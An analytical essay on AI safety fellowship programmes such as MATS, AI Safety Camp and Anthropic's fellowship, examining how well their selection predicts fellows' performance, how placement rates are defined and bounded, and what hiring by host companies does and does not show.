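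The last column adds all the other data that MATS had in a usable form: education, counts of the skills listed in the application and, for cohorts 8 and 9, reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. The site repeatedly summarises the result as "under 25%", although two of its three figures are higher.

The summary may be more accurate than the figures. A regression tends to fit the people used to build it better than it would fit new ones. With nine predictors and 55 fellows, it would explain about a sixth of the variation on average even if every predictor were random noise. If the three skill counts were entered as separate predictors, the standard correction reduces the variation explained in the three cohorts to roughly zero, 23% and 12%. The application therefore had no detectable predictive power in cohort 7 and modest predictive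 power in the other two.

Most of the selection process's predictive power seems to come from human judgement. On its own, a set of four reviewers' scores explained 16% of the variation in ratings in cohort 8 and 18% in cohort 9. When MATS had an LLM sort the skills in the same applications into familiar, applied and expert, the counts explained 5% and 6%, which is about what noise would give. MATS rightly calls the comparison unfair to the 2026 process, whose full rubric produces richer scores than these counts. Among the individual reviewers' scores, the one for publication record was the most consistent predictor, according to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, and it also predicted who would publish after the fellowship. This is plausible, since people who have written papers tend to write more.

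The 2026 composite has had one outside check. Mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations who shared a stream gave some of its applicants a five-hour take-home test in research engineering, designed independently of MATS's rubric. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and the test score among the 87 people who completed the test, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.26. This is disappointing because technical execution is the composite's second-largest component.

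### Why weak correlations may mislead

All of these studies leave out most applicants. The coding-test study covers only fellows, and the take-home study covers only applicants the shared stream had already shortlisted. Correlations shrink when a sample covers a narrow range of scores, an effect statisticians call range restriction. For example, height matters a lot in basketball, but much less among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall.

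Selecting people by test score can greatly weaken the test's measured correlation with performance. Suppose the correlation between a test and research performance is 0.5 among all applicants, both follow bell curves, and a programme admits the top 6% on the test alone. Among those admitted, the correlation drops to about 0.21. A study of 70 fellows has a margin of error of about 0.24, so its result would often be statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an analyst might conclude that a very useful test was worthless.

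This kind of shrinkage was probably milder at MATS than in the example, because MATS did not admit people on the coding test alone, and an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78 means that the scores of admitted and rejected applicants overlapped a lot. But selecting on several criteria at once can also hide a test's value. Someone with a mediocre coding score gets into MATS only if something else is outstanding, such as a strong paper, while someone with a brilliant score can get in with an ordinary research record. If coding and research experience both help, mentors may well rate the two fellows equally, and the coding test will look useless among fellows even though it was informative about applicants. The effect can even turn a positive relationship negative, which may have happened in cohorts 7 and 8.

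So the finding supports only a narrow conclusion, that an employer looking at two MATS fellows shouldn't prefer the one with the higher CodeSignal score. It doesn't support dropping the coding test or giving it less weight, as MATS's analysis recommends, because it is unknown whether MATS would admit worse fellows without the test. The only direct way to find out would be to admit some people regardless of their scores and see how they do. MATS does not seem to have fully followed the recommendation. MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the admissions page for the following round, still lists coding assessments among the possible steps, and the winter 2027 process includes one.

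### How good are the ratings?

Another problem is that the mentors' ratings overlap heavily. Mentors score each fellow on skill in the research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single underlying score accounted for between 60 and 69% of the variation in these ratings in the four cohorts studied. If the four ratings were unrelated, it would account for about 25%.

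The four ratings seem to be similar because of a halo effect, in which a mentor forms one general impression and lets it influence every answer. Good researchers may instead be good at everything, but that seems less likely because skill at running experiments and knowledge of AI safety are quite different. An employer would therefore learn little more from the four ratings than whether the mentor was impressed.

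Mentors also vary in how generously they rate. Rockoff and Speroni (2011) studied evaluations of new schoolteachers and found that some evaluators applied much more lenient standards than others. Ratings from the teachers' mentors predicted effectiveness much better when comparing teachers rated by the same mentor than when comparing across mentors. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so most mentors have few or no other fellows to compare theirs with. A 7 from a severe mentor may mean more than an 8 from a generous one, and the MATS correlations don't adjust for this. This noise makes real relationships harder to detect, and some of the unexplained variation in ratings probably reflects differences between mentors rather than fellows.

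Reviewers also score fellows' research plans, but these scores agree only weakly with mentors' ratings. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between the two of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7, 8 and 9, and almost no correlation between plan scores and whether the fellow later published. If mentors and reviewers agree so little about who is doing well, an application form is unlikely to predict it.

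The ratings also don't show whether MATS is getting better at choosing. According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from cohort 6 to cohort 9, although cohort 9, unlike earlier cohorts, had a partly centralised review. The site suggests that the quality of the applicant pool sets a ceiling. Alternatively, mentors may rate fellows against what they have come to expect of a MATS fellow, in which case the average would stay near 7 even if the fellows improved a great deal.

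### What an offer tells an employer

Admission to MATS alone is a reason for an employer to rate someone somewhat above a typical applicant. A mentor chose that person over others, usually after an interview or a work test, and working researchers probably have some idea whom they want to work with. This assumption about mentors is plausible but untested, because the MATS data don't compare admitted and rejected applicants on the same research.

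How much information the offer adds depends on what the employer has already seen. The composite comes mostly from experience that is also on the applicant's CV, so for an employer who reads CVs carefully, it does what Burdett called sorting. The work tests can add more. Many empirical streams asked for a test of research taste, in which applicants assess an imaginary research direction, and 393 people took it. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports a correlation of only 0.03 between the scores and the composite, so the scores are new information. Streams ranked 47% of the people whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below. MATS flagged another 24 people for misusing AI tools. Their average score was as high as the top group's, but the streams mostly passed them over. MATS couldn't yet check whether people who do well on this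 test also do good research in the fellowship.

An offer reflects one mentor's judgement about fit with one research agenda, and doesn't show that a fellow has met a common standard. MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* reports a median correlation of about 0.20 between the composite and a stream's own ranking, and for some streams the correlation is negative. Interpretability streams gave more weight to mathematics and research skills, while streams on AI control, which studies how to keep untrusted models in check, gave more to software engineering and soft skills. These differences make sense because the streams need different people. An employer who knows the stream therefore learns much more from the offer than one who sees only "MATS" on the CV.

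Admission is least useful for distinguishing between applicants near the cutoff. At least one stream also wanted each of the 63 applicants on the waiting list, but there weren't enough places. If one of them and a new fellow applied for the same job the week after offers went out, the MATS result would give the employer very little reason to prefer the fellow.

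## Where fellows go afterwards

If employers value a completed fellowship, former fellows should get jobs. Programmes usually report this as a placement rate, the share of a particular group of former fellows who hold a given kind of job at a given time. MATS's current figure is 80%. Recruitment pages often leave out the group, the date or the definition of the job, and changing any of these can change the rate a lot.

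The date of a survey affects where it finds former fellows, because people change jobs. Johannes Treutlein did MATS in summer 2022, according to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, a copy of its home page from August 2026. He then began a doctorate at CHAI, an AI safety research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. A survey would have recorded him as a doctoral student in 2023 and as an employee of an AI company in 2025. Thomas Larsen, who started MATS that same summer, has since worked at a research nonprofit, founded an advocacy organisation and moved to the AI Futures Project. Each move could change how a survey classified them, even if the fellowship had done nothing new for them.

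### The 2024 alumni survey

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. The most recent alumni had finished less than a year earlier, and the first about two years earlier.

Of those who replied, 56 (78%) were doing alignment work, meaning research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Thirty-five (49% of respondents) had a job or internship in alignment or AI control, and the other 21 (29%) were doing alignment research independently.

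An organisation chose to take on each of the 35, whereas nobody has to hire an independent researcher, so the two groups are different evidence about the fellowship's value as a credential. MATS doesn't separate permanent jobs from internships, though. Many independent researchers live on grants, and the fellowship could have helped them get funded, since grantmakers may well consider it. But "independent" also covers people who wanted a job and couldn't find one. One respondent had been applying for AI safety posts for years and found short-term grants too stressful to keep relying on. Across the whole survey, 39% said job recommendations would help them.

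MATS also reported that 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer. That figure leaves out everyone who didn't apply or who failed in the first round, so it isn't a placement rate for all respondents. At most 39 people gave details, so MATS knew of at most 25 acceptances, or about 35% of respondents.

The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of MATS respondents, a master's for another 40% and a doctorate for 20%. MATS reported degrees and jobs separately, so its figures don't show how jobs differed by degree.

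### What the missing replies could change

About 85 alumni didn't answer. If a share *r* of alumni reply, and a share *p* of those have the kind of job in question, the true share for all alumni lies between

*rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*).

The lower bound assumes that none of the non-respondents has such a job, and the upper bound assumes that all of them do. The table shows both bounds for the 2024 survey, along with estimates under two less extreme assumptions.

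| Assumption about the 85 who didn't reply | All alumni in alignment work | All alumni with an alignment job or internship |
|---|---|---|
| None were in the field | 36% | 22% |
| Half as likely as respondents | 57% | 35% |
| Just as likely as respondents | 78% | 49% |
| All were in the field | 90% | 76% |

Neither extreme is believable. People with good news are probably more likely to answer a careers survey, which suggests the true figure is somewhat below 78%. But some of the alumni who didn't respond were presumably busy with their new jobs.

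The gap between the bounds is always 1 − *r*, the share of alumni who did not reply, which here is 54 percentage points. To narrow it to ten points, a programme would need replies from 90% of its alumni, but it could also look up where they work. MATS told a reader who asked about jobs at AI companies that it was doing this separately, because the survey was incomplete and alumni's employers are usually public.

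### Who counts as working on capabilities

Critics worry that these programmes train people who then make AI systems more powerful, which the field calls capabilities work. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents were doing this, and later corrected the figure to 1.4%, or one person out of 72.

The first figure came from five people. MATS removed two of them because they hadn't completed the programme in the period the survey covered. Two of the remaining three answered only in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Including those two would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS argues that this would mislead, because several other alumni also answered that late. That's a fair objection, but one survey has still produced three percentages, and the largest is five times the smallest.

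The three jobs are also hard to classify. MATS quotes the descriptions in the EA Forum version of its report. One person was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model. Another did both alignment and pretraining there. The third described working at an incubator on start-ups that boost AI safety, which is not the kind of work the critics object to. Respondents decided for themselves whether their work counted as alignment, capabilities or both. Alumni on the safety teams of AI companies generally chose alignment, and some chose both.

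### Five months after the extension

MATS followed up more closely with a smaller group, the fellows whose extension ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024. Of the 50 people who applied, 36 got in. They had been selected twice, first for MATS and then for the extension, and had done about six months of research in total, so they should have been among the more employable fellows.

Eighteen of the 36 fellows answered about five months after the extension ended. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work and three had no job. The share of all 36 working full-time on AI safety was therefore between 31%, if none of the non-respondents were, and 81%, if all of them were.

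Few of those who answered had joined a safety organisation. Six were independent researchers, four were doing doctorates, and one had co-founded an organisation, Decode Research. MATS reports 6% (one person) at technical safety organisations in its summary, but about 17% (three people) at "established orgs" in a later passage. The second count may include people whose employer wasn't a safety organisation, but MATS doesn't explain the difference.

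The definition of safety work also seems generous. One fellow was building skills in an industry job outside AI safety, and another had a non-safety technical job at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable AI models). If all these figures describe the same 18 people, MATS must have counted both fellows as doing some safety-related work, because its two categories leave out only the three people without jobs.

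Most of the fellows had aimed for a frontier lab. Several tried to join one, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to do so and succeeded. At least one who had hoped for a lab job was unemployed five months later.

This is a striking result for a programme whose recruitment pages name Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its alumni's employers. But MATS can have compared plans with outcomes for at most 16 fellows, because only 16 filled in the survey about their plans. Five months is also a short follow-up period. Treutlein joined Anthropic about two years after his time at MATS, so a similar follow-up in early 2023 would have missed his move there.

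The fellows' worries suggest some reasons. Most doubted they had the technical experience the labs wanted, and they mentioned a requirement of three to five years in software or machine-learning engineering. A fellowship of a few months can't satisfy a lab that insists on this. Others had visa problems or lived far from any safety organisation. MATS called the unemployment a partial failure in preparing fellows to leave, and proposed more career coaching and backup plans.

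### The 80% figure

In its 2025 call for applications to cohort 9, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In its summer 2026 call, MATS dropped the graduation cutoff and claimed about 80% of alumni, then restored the cutoff in its autumn 2026 call, with the same 80% figure. The August 2026 home page also listed 80% of alumni without the cutoff, near a total of over 527 researchers on the page, so a reader would reasonably conclude that about 420 former fellows work in the field.

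The version with the limit is the one to use. The percentage stayed at 80 while the total grew from 446 to more than 527, as we would expect if MATS kept quoting a single calculation about a fixed group. The limit is also sensible because it gives everyone time to finish an extension and look for work. But it excludes all the fellows of 2025 and 2026, when cohorts were larger and more people were competing for the available jobs.

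The 78% figure from 2024 and the newer 80% figure aren't comparable, so they don't show a rise. The 2024 figure covered alignment and control, while the newer one covers safety and security, which is broader. The 2024 figure also describes only the people who answered a survey. MATS doesn't explain in its calls for applications whether the 80% comes from another survey or from looking people up, or whether it includes independent researchers.

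According to the cohort 9 call, more than 200 of the pre-2025 alumni worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and other organisations. MATS had taken in about 450 people by then, including the 2025 fellows, so there were fewer than 450 pre-2025 alumni, and at least 44% of them worked at organisations like these. The equivalent minimum from the 2024 survey is 22%. Much of the increase may come from MATS knowing where more of its alumni are. If MATS counted correctly, though, the 44% minimum rules out the most pessimistic readings of the 2024 survey for this later group.

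MATS also says that 10% of pre-2025 alumni have co-founded an active start-up in AI safety or security. This is weak evidence about how employers view the fellowship, because founders don't need an employer to hire them. They may need funding from investors or grantmakers, who could take the fellowship into account.

A newer MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, can't settle the matter because only 123 people volunteered replies, about 27% of the roughly 450 who had been through the programme. Even if the data were perfect, that response rate would leave the bounds more than 70 points apart. The table of outcomes, on the largely AI-written website of selection analyses, also has implausible figures. It puts 94% of one group of 18 people at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs. Some people on a lab's safety team might reasonably tick both, but it is unlikely that nearly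 everyone did. The accompanying summary gives a range of 50 to 80% or more for safety organisations, although nearly every row in the table is higher than that. A coding error seems the most likely explanation, so neither column is reliable as a placement rate.

In *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September, MATS calls its understanding of its own impact "more qualitative than it should be". The new analyst will decide what data to collect about fellows' careers, check the data and consolidate the old records. The advertisement also lists "credentials", along with training and community, among the ways MATS hopes to relieve the field's shortage of talent.

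### Hired by strangers or by mentors?

MATS doesn't employ its fellows as researchers afterwards, so its placements look like better evidence that outside employers value the fellowship as a credential than the placements of a company that hires its own fellows. But all eight employers named in the cohort 9 call also appear in the summer 2026 call as places where MATS mentors work.

When a mentor's organisation hires the fellow, it doesn't need the credential any more than a host company does, but the job counts as much towards MATS's placement rate as one with an employer that didn't know the fellow. The distinction is less clear at a large employer such as Google DeepMind, where one team may know nothing about a fellow whom another team supervised.

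The most useful split would therefore be between alumni who joined their mentor's organisation and those who went elsewhere. The MATS figures above don't separate these groups, but MATS should be able to do so fairly easily because it knows who every fellow's mentor was.

### Labs, nonprofits, government and doctorates

AI Safety Camp lists positions instead of giving a rate. In its 2025 fundraising appeal for the eleventh edition, it named the organisations its alumni had gone to and how many had gone to each. The entries add up to at least 57 positions: 29 jobs, 7 internships, 4 scholarships, 1 contract and at least 16 founders' roles. The founders' roles were at ten organisations, the same number it reported in its parallel appeal on the funding site Manifund.

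The table shows this list beside the two MATS samples, with MATS's percentages converted to numbers of people. A dash means the programme gave no separate count.

| Destination | MATS alumni, 2024 (72 people) | MATS extension fellows, late 2024 (18 people) | AI Safety Camp alumni (57 known positions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | – | 1, outside safety | 5 |
| Other jobs, internships and scholarships | 35, including any at labs | 1 or 3 at established organisations, 1 in industry | 36 |
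| Own organisation | – | 1 | 16 |
| Doctorate | – | 4 | – |
| Independent research | 21 | 6 | – |
| No employment | – | 3 | – |

The columns can't be used to rank the programmes. AI Safety Camp counted the positions it knew alumni had ever taken, so one person may appear twice. Seven of the positions were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, so some people must have moved on. The list sets a minimum for how many people found places in the field, but without the total number of alumni, it can't show a newcomer's chances.

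Only 5 of the 57 positions were at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, two of them internships and one a contract. Most of the rest were at small nonprofits and start-ups, and more than a quarter of all 57 were founders' roles. The online, part-time camp seems to have led mainly to positions at new organisations, though its organisers may also be more likely to hear about people who stayed close to it.

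AI Safety Camp doesn't want more people to work at the labs. It considers jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance and has serious concerns about the other companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. MATS, however, mentions in its recruitment material that alumni have gone to work on safety at OpenAI. A fellow hired there would therefore raise MATS's placement rate but count as a loss for AI Safety Camp. We have no neutral way to settle this disagreement, but a programme that reported its lab hires separately would let readers judge those hires for themselves.

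Government is the hardest destination to measure. Joseph Bloom, a MATS alumnus, leads the model transparency team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and one respondent to the 2024 survey was working on AI policy in the US government. Neither programme reports how many others there are. Doctorates are nearly as hard to count. A fellow who returns to an interrupted doctorate hasn't found a new position, unlike one who wins a place because of a paper from the fellowship. MATS's review of the extension counts entering and continuing a doctorate together.

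Grants are the other visible outcome. AI Safety Camp reports $1.4 million in later grants to projects that began there. Three of the 11 projects on its list of grant amounts received more than 80% of the money. Outside funders were evidently willing to back a few teams heavily, but the grants are weak evidence about the typical participant.

AI Safety Camp has also commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess its impact. Most programmes invite less scrutiny, although the camp lists two of Arb's founders among its alumni. Arb cautioned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so those who joined the field afterwards might have done so without it.

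### Programmes without a usable figure

There seems to be no public placement rate for SPAR, ERA:AI, Pivotal or GovAI with a stated sample, date and definition of the jobs it covers. Without one, outsiders can't tell how well these programs' fellows do. GovAI's fellows, for example, could easily do better than MATS's.

LASR Labs has told applicants that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, compared with 80% for MATS. LASR's figure may well be accurate, since its cohorts are small and it should be able to keep track of everyone. But MATS counted only people who were in the field at the time, whereas "have gone on to work" could include someone who took a six-month contract and then left the field, or someone whose next step was another fellowship.

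## Fellowships run by AI companies

Independent programmes need other organisations to hire their fellows, whereas an AI company can hire its own. Anthropic has hired more than a third of its past fellows. This hiring rate makes the fellowship a promising route into the company, but it is weak evidence that the fellowship works as a credential.

A company that runs a fellowship uses it as a job trial. The company sees the fellows' work firsthand before deciding whether to hire them, so it doesn't need a credential to judge them. The share of fellows it hires, called the conversion rate, is therefore evidence about the fellowship as a job trial, while evidence about its value as a credential has to come from fellows who went elsewhere.

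### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's fellows work 40 hours a week for four months on projects that its researchers supervise. For the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic advertised pay of $3,850 a week in the US and about $15,000 a month for computing and other research costs. Fellows mostly use open-source models and public interfaces rather than the company's internal systems. They work remotely or in shared offices in Berkeley and London, which their mentors visit. Anthropic doesn't guarantee anyone a job afterwards. It also doesn't sponsor visas, and fellows must already have the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada.

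The programme looked even more like a trial in 2025. Fellowships initially lasted about two months, and Anthropic could extend them by four more if the collaboration was going well. Anthropic told applicants in its August 2025 advertisement that outside collaborations had given its teams "substantial evidence that someone might be a good hire". A third-party firm employed the fellows, so Anthropic could try people out without hiring them.

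Applicants in August 2025 had a 90-minute coding test, a 55-minute coding interview, a 15-minute research discussion and a five-hour project with a half-hour review, a little over eight hours in total, plus references. A four-month fellowship gives the company nearly 700 hours of work to judge, including the slow parts of research that no interview covers.

Anthropic's fellowship is an expensive way to recruit. Four months' stipend comes to about $65,000, and the research budget adds up to $60,000. If 35 to 40% of fellows join, Anthropic spends roughly $310,000 to $360,000 per hire, before counting the mentors' time. But it also gets the fellows' research. In a 2025 advertisement for someone to run the programme, Anthropic credited the fellowship and similar programmes with most of its Alignment Science team's recent papers and most of the team's recent hires. It didn't separate its own fellows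 from those who came through other programmes.

Anthropic's fellowship programme has grown and now has five streams: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and society. According to a July 2026 posting, Constellation supports fellows working on safety and security, while the company directly supports those on projects focused on capabilities (Anthropic, 2026). More employers probably recognise "Anthropic" on a CV than "MATS", but they can no longer assume that an Anthropic fellow did safety research.

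### What the hiring figures count

Some published hiring figures for the programme cover fellows who joined Anthropic, while others cover job offers. Blockchain News reported that 40% of fellows had joined full-time as of December 2025. In an advertisement with a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic put the share who received offers at over 40%. By 1 May, Anthropic (2026) had changed this to between 25 and 50% in a posting for economics and policy fellows. The programme's current page puts the share who joined at over 35%.

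| Source | Group | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain News, on December 2025 | Fellows up to then | Joined full-time | 40% |
| Anthropic, advertisement closing 12 January 2026 | "Previous cohorts" | Received a full-time offer | Over 40% |
| Anthropic, posting of 1 May 2026 | "Previous cohorts" | Received a full-time offer | 25–50% |
| Anthropic, programme page, autumn 2026 | "Past cohorts" | Joined to work full-time on AI safety | Over 35% |

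The first two figures almost certainly describe only the first cohort, because no other cohort had finished by the winter. The first was due to last six months from March 2025, while the second began in October and its extended fellowships ran until April 2026. The publication figures also suggest this. In January, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows in "previous cohorts" had produced papers, but by May it gave the same figure for just one earlier cohort, which *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) identifies as the first.

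If Anthropic kept to its plan of 10 to 15 people for the first cohort, "over 40%" means five to seven people, and each person accounts for 7 to 10 percentage points. A single declined offer could therefore explain the difference between 40% joining and 40% receiving offers.

The second cohort had 32 fellows, chosen from 2,000 applicants (1.6%), according to Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025). If the offer rate of 25 to 50% covers this cohort, between 8 and 16 fellows received offers. Anthropic doesn't explain the range. It may give the rates of the lowest and highest cohorts, in which case the overall rate depends mostly on the larger cohorts' rates.

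People normally need an offer before they can join, so if the two 2026 figures cover the same cohorts, the current figure of over 35% means that more than 35% of fellows received offers, which is well inside the range. The fall from 40% to 35% doesn't show that a fellow's chances got worse, because Anthropic changed what it counts. The earlier figure counted offers, while the current one counts people who accepted and specifies jobs in AI safety, so it may exclude fellows who joined teams working on something else.

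Anthropic doesn't say how many fellows its "past cohorts" include, so it is hard to tell how many people the 35% represents. The first two cohorts had about 42 to 47 people, of whom 35% would be 15 to 17. If the figure covered all of the more than 200 fellows since early 2025, at least 70 would have joined. That is probably too many, since the cohort that started on 20 July 2026 runs until November. The true number is likely in between. For someone deciding whether to apply, "a little over a third" is the best summary, because it covers more people than the first cohort's rate and counts jobs that people actually took.

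Much less is known about the others. Anthropic reports that it has supported "many more" fellows to work full-time on safety at other organisations, but it gives no number and names no employers. Some fellows may also return to what they were doing before. Bilgehan Sel, the fellow in Virginia Tech's article, was in the middle of a doctorate when he got his place. Without a breakdown, it is unclear how many of the remaining two-thirds found safety jobs, returned to a university or were still looking. Their careers would show whether other employers accept the fellowship, so even a high conversion rate doesn't settle the second of the five tests.

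### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Safety Fellowship is the closest counterpart. The pilot runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI (2026) offered fellows a monthly stipend, mentors from its staff and credits for using its models, but no access to internal systems. They can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley, where many of Anthropic's fellows also work. Particle's *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* gives the stipend as $3,850 a week and the computing budget as about $15,000 a month, the same as Anthropic's.

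The two companies differ more in what they tell applicants about jobs. Anthropic lists interest in working there full-time as one sign that someone may be a good fit for its fellowship. OpenAI's announcement does not mention jobs at the company, and describes the aim as supporting independent research and developing new talent. OpenAI may still hire some fellows, since its researchers will have worked with them for months. OpenAI's programme had been running for about three weeks in early October 2026, so it had no placement results yet.

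The number of future posts is also uncertain. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI announced the programme hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. A company can employ safety researchers on other teams, but a fellow hoping to stay would want to know which team might take her.

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to run its own safety fellowship, but its researchers mentor fellows through MATS. MATS lists a London stream with Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist on DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team, whose projects include ways to limit sabotage and data poisoning by AI systems. DeepMind staff see fellows work for twelve weeks, much as in a job trial, while MATS handles admissions and stipends. It is also less noticeable when a fellow doesn't join DeepMind afterwards, because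 the programme on her CV belongs to MATS.

### When the host makes no offer

When a company doesn't hire one of its fellows, other employers may well notice. They could reasonably wonder why Anthropic, for example, didn't hire someone after watching them work for four months.

Economists have studied the same problem among people who lose their jobs. In *Layoffs and Lemons* (1991), Robert Gibbons and Lawrence Katz assumed that a firm knows its own workers' abilities better than other firms do. When it can choose whom to lay off, it keeps the workers it values most. Other firms understand this, so they think less of someone who was laid off and offer lower pay. When a whole plant closes, good workers lose their jobs too, so other firms have no reason to think less of the people who worked there. Gibbons and Katz therefore predicted that workers who lost their jobs in a plant closure would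 earn more in their next job than otherwise similar workers who were laid off. They found this pattern in American survey data from 1984 and 1986, and the laid-off workers also took longer to find work.

A fellowship ends for everyone on a fixed date, as in a plant closure, but the host then chooses whom to keep, as in a selective layoff. The end of a MATS fellowship is closer to a plant closure because MATS doesn't hire any of its fellows as researchers, though an employer might still ask why the mentor's organisation didn't hire the fellow.

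An example with invented numbers shows how much a missing offer could matter. Imagine 100 fellows at one company. Outside employers believe that 60 are strong researchers and 40 are weaker, but can't tell which are which. The host has a better idea, though it makes mistakes. It makes offers to 55% of the strong fellows (33 people) and 10% of the weaker ones (4 people). Of the 63 fellows without an offer, 27 are strong. By Bayes' rule,

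P(strong | no offer) = (0.60 × 0.45) / (0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.27 / 0.63 ≈ 0.43.

An outside employer who learns only that the host made no offer should lower her estimate from 60% to 43%. If she learns instead that the host made an offer, she should raise it from 60% to about 89%.

That is a substantial drop, but it doesn't mean the fellowship has harmed the fellow's prospects. The employer will usually compare him with her other applicants. If only 20% of them are strong, a fellow without an offer is still more than twice as likely to be strong, because his selection for the fellowship raised her estimate by more than the missing offer lowers it. The fellowship would hurt him only if she already knew enough about him to think him strong before he started.

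### Reasons a good fellow might not stay

The host may have too few posts. Suppose it can identify the 60 strong fellows perfectly, which is the worst case for anyone it passes over. With 25 posts, it leaves 35 strong fellows among the 75 without offers, or 47%. With 50 posts, it leaves only 10 among 50, or 20%. In general, if a share *p* of fellows are strong and a share *q* receive offers, with *q* no larger than *p*, then at least

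(*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

of the rest are strong. A company that hires generously is therefore a worse place to be passed over. The 25 and 50% in this example are the two ends of Anthropic's published range, so a missing offer from Anthropic could be a mild or a fairly serious mark against someone, depending on the cohort.

It isn't clear how far a shortage of research jobs explains Anthropic's decisions. The company says its staff is growing quickly, but the fellowship has grown quickly too. The first two cohorts had about 45 people in total, and more than 150 have joined since. The number of suitable jobs may not have kept up.

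Visas are a weaker explanation at Anthropic than they might seem. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, which keeps some people out of the program, but those who get in can already work in one of the three countries. It does sponsor visas for regular employees, though it warns that it can't do so successfully for every role or candidate. Visas are most likely to be a problem for fellows whose permission to work is temporary, such as the foreign students in the US whom Anthropic accepted in 2025 if their student visas made them eligible for full-time work. These fellows could be difficult to hire even if their research was excellent.

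Some fellows prefer other work, perhaps because they want to finish a doctorate, start an organisation or avoid working for a company that builds frontier models. An outsider often knows only that a former fellow doesn't work at the host, not whether he received an offer. If five of the strong fellows in the first example turn their offers down, 68 of the 100 end up elsewhere and 32 of those are strong, which raises the strong share of this group from 43% to 47%. The increase is small because most fellows who receive offers still accept them. Anthropic's preference for applicants who would like to work there probably makes refusals rarer. Fellows who turn down an offer also have a good reason to mention it in their next application, so an employer may assume that applicants who don't mention an offer didn't receive one.

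Most fellows are better protected by outsiders' ability to check their work. Gibbons and Katz's argument depends on the current employer knowing things that other firms can't easily find out. Roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's fellows have published work from the programme, and another employer can read the paper and phone the mentor. If the paper and the reference are both good, not getting an offer should matter much less. Fellows with nothing published are at greater risk, because an employer has less evidence to weigh against the host's decision, and the mentor who could speak for them works for the company that didn't hire them.

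Nobody seems to have published evidence on whether employers mark fellows down in this way. Anthropic's statement that many fellows went on to safety work elsewhere suggests that leaving without a job there doesn't end a career in the field. But it doesn't separate the fellows Anthropic passed over from those who turned it down, and employers might treat the two groups differently. The nearest equivalent to a plant closure would be a cohort that finished during a publicly known hiring freeze at the host while other employers were still recruiting. If those fellows found jobs more easily than similar fellows whom the host had passed over in a normal year, employers would probably be drawing the adverse inference.

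## How much of the outcome is due to the fellowship

Suppose 80% of a programme's fellows are working in AI safety two years later, compared with 30% of the applicants it rejected. The fellowship can't account for the whole 50-point gap, because the programme picked people who looked promising, and some of them would have entered the field anyway. If 50% of the fellows would have been working in AI safety without the fellowship, its effect is 30 points. The other 20 points are the selection effect, the gap that would have existed between the two groups without the fellowship.

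The split works for any outcome. Write *Y₁* for a person's outcome with the fellowship and *Y₀* for the same person's outcome without it. Then

E[*Y₁* | fellow] − E[*Y₀* | rejected] = (E[*Y₁* | fellow] − E[*Y₀* | fellow]) + (E[*Y₀* | fellow] − E[*Y₀* | rejected]).

The first bracket is the programme's effect on its fellows and the second is the selection effect. Anyone with good records can measure the left side, but both brackets contain the counterfactual E[*Y₀* | fellow], which is how the fellows would have done without the fellowship. Nobody can observe that because they all took part. If it were 75% in the example instead of 50%, the same 50-point gap between 80% and 30% would consist of a programme effect of 5 points and a selection effect of 45.

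There seems to be no published controlled study of how much an AI safety fellowship changes its participants' outcomes. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, audited 17 of them, including MATS, SPAR, LASR Labs, Astra, AI Safety Camp and the Anthropic fellowship. None had published a comparison group of any kind, and those that discussed what would have happened without the programme relied on asking participants. Better evidence may exist in private. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, has investigated MATS's impact several times in detail without releasing the results. He didn't mention whether it compared fellows with anyone else. ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps, hopes to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

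Kidd also objected that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster, not only to bring in people who would never have entered it otherwise. This means it matters when the effect is measured. If a fellowship brings everyone in a year early, a study six months after it ends could find a large effect and one five years later could find none, even though the field has gained a year of work from each fellow.

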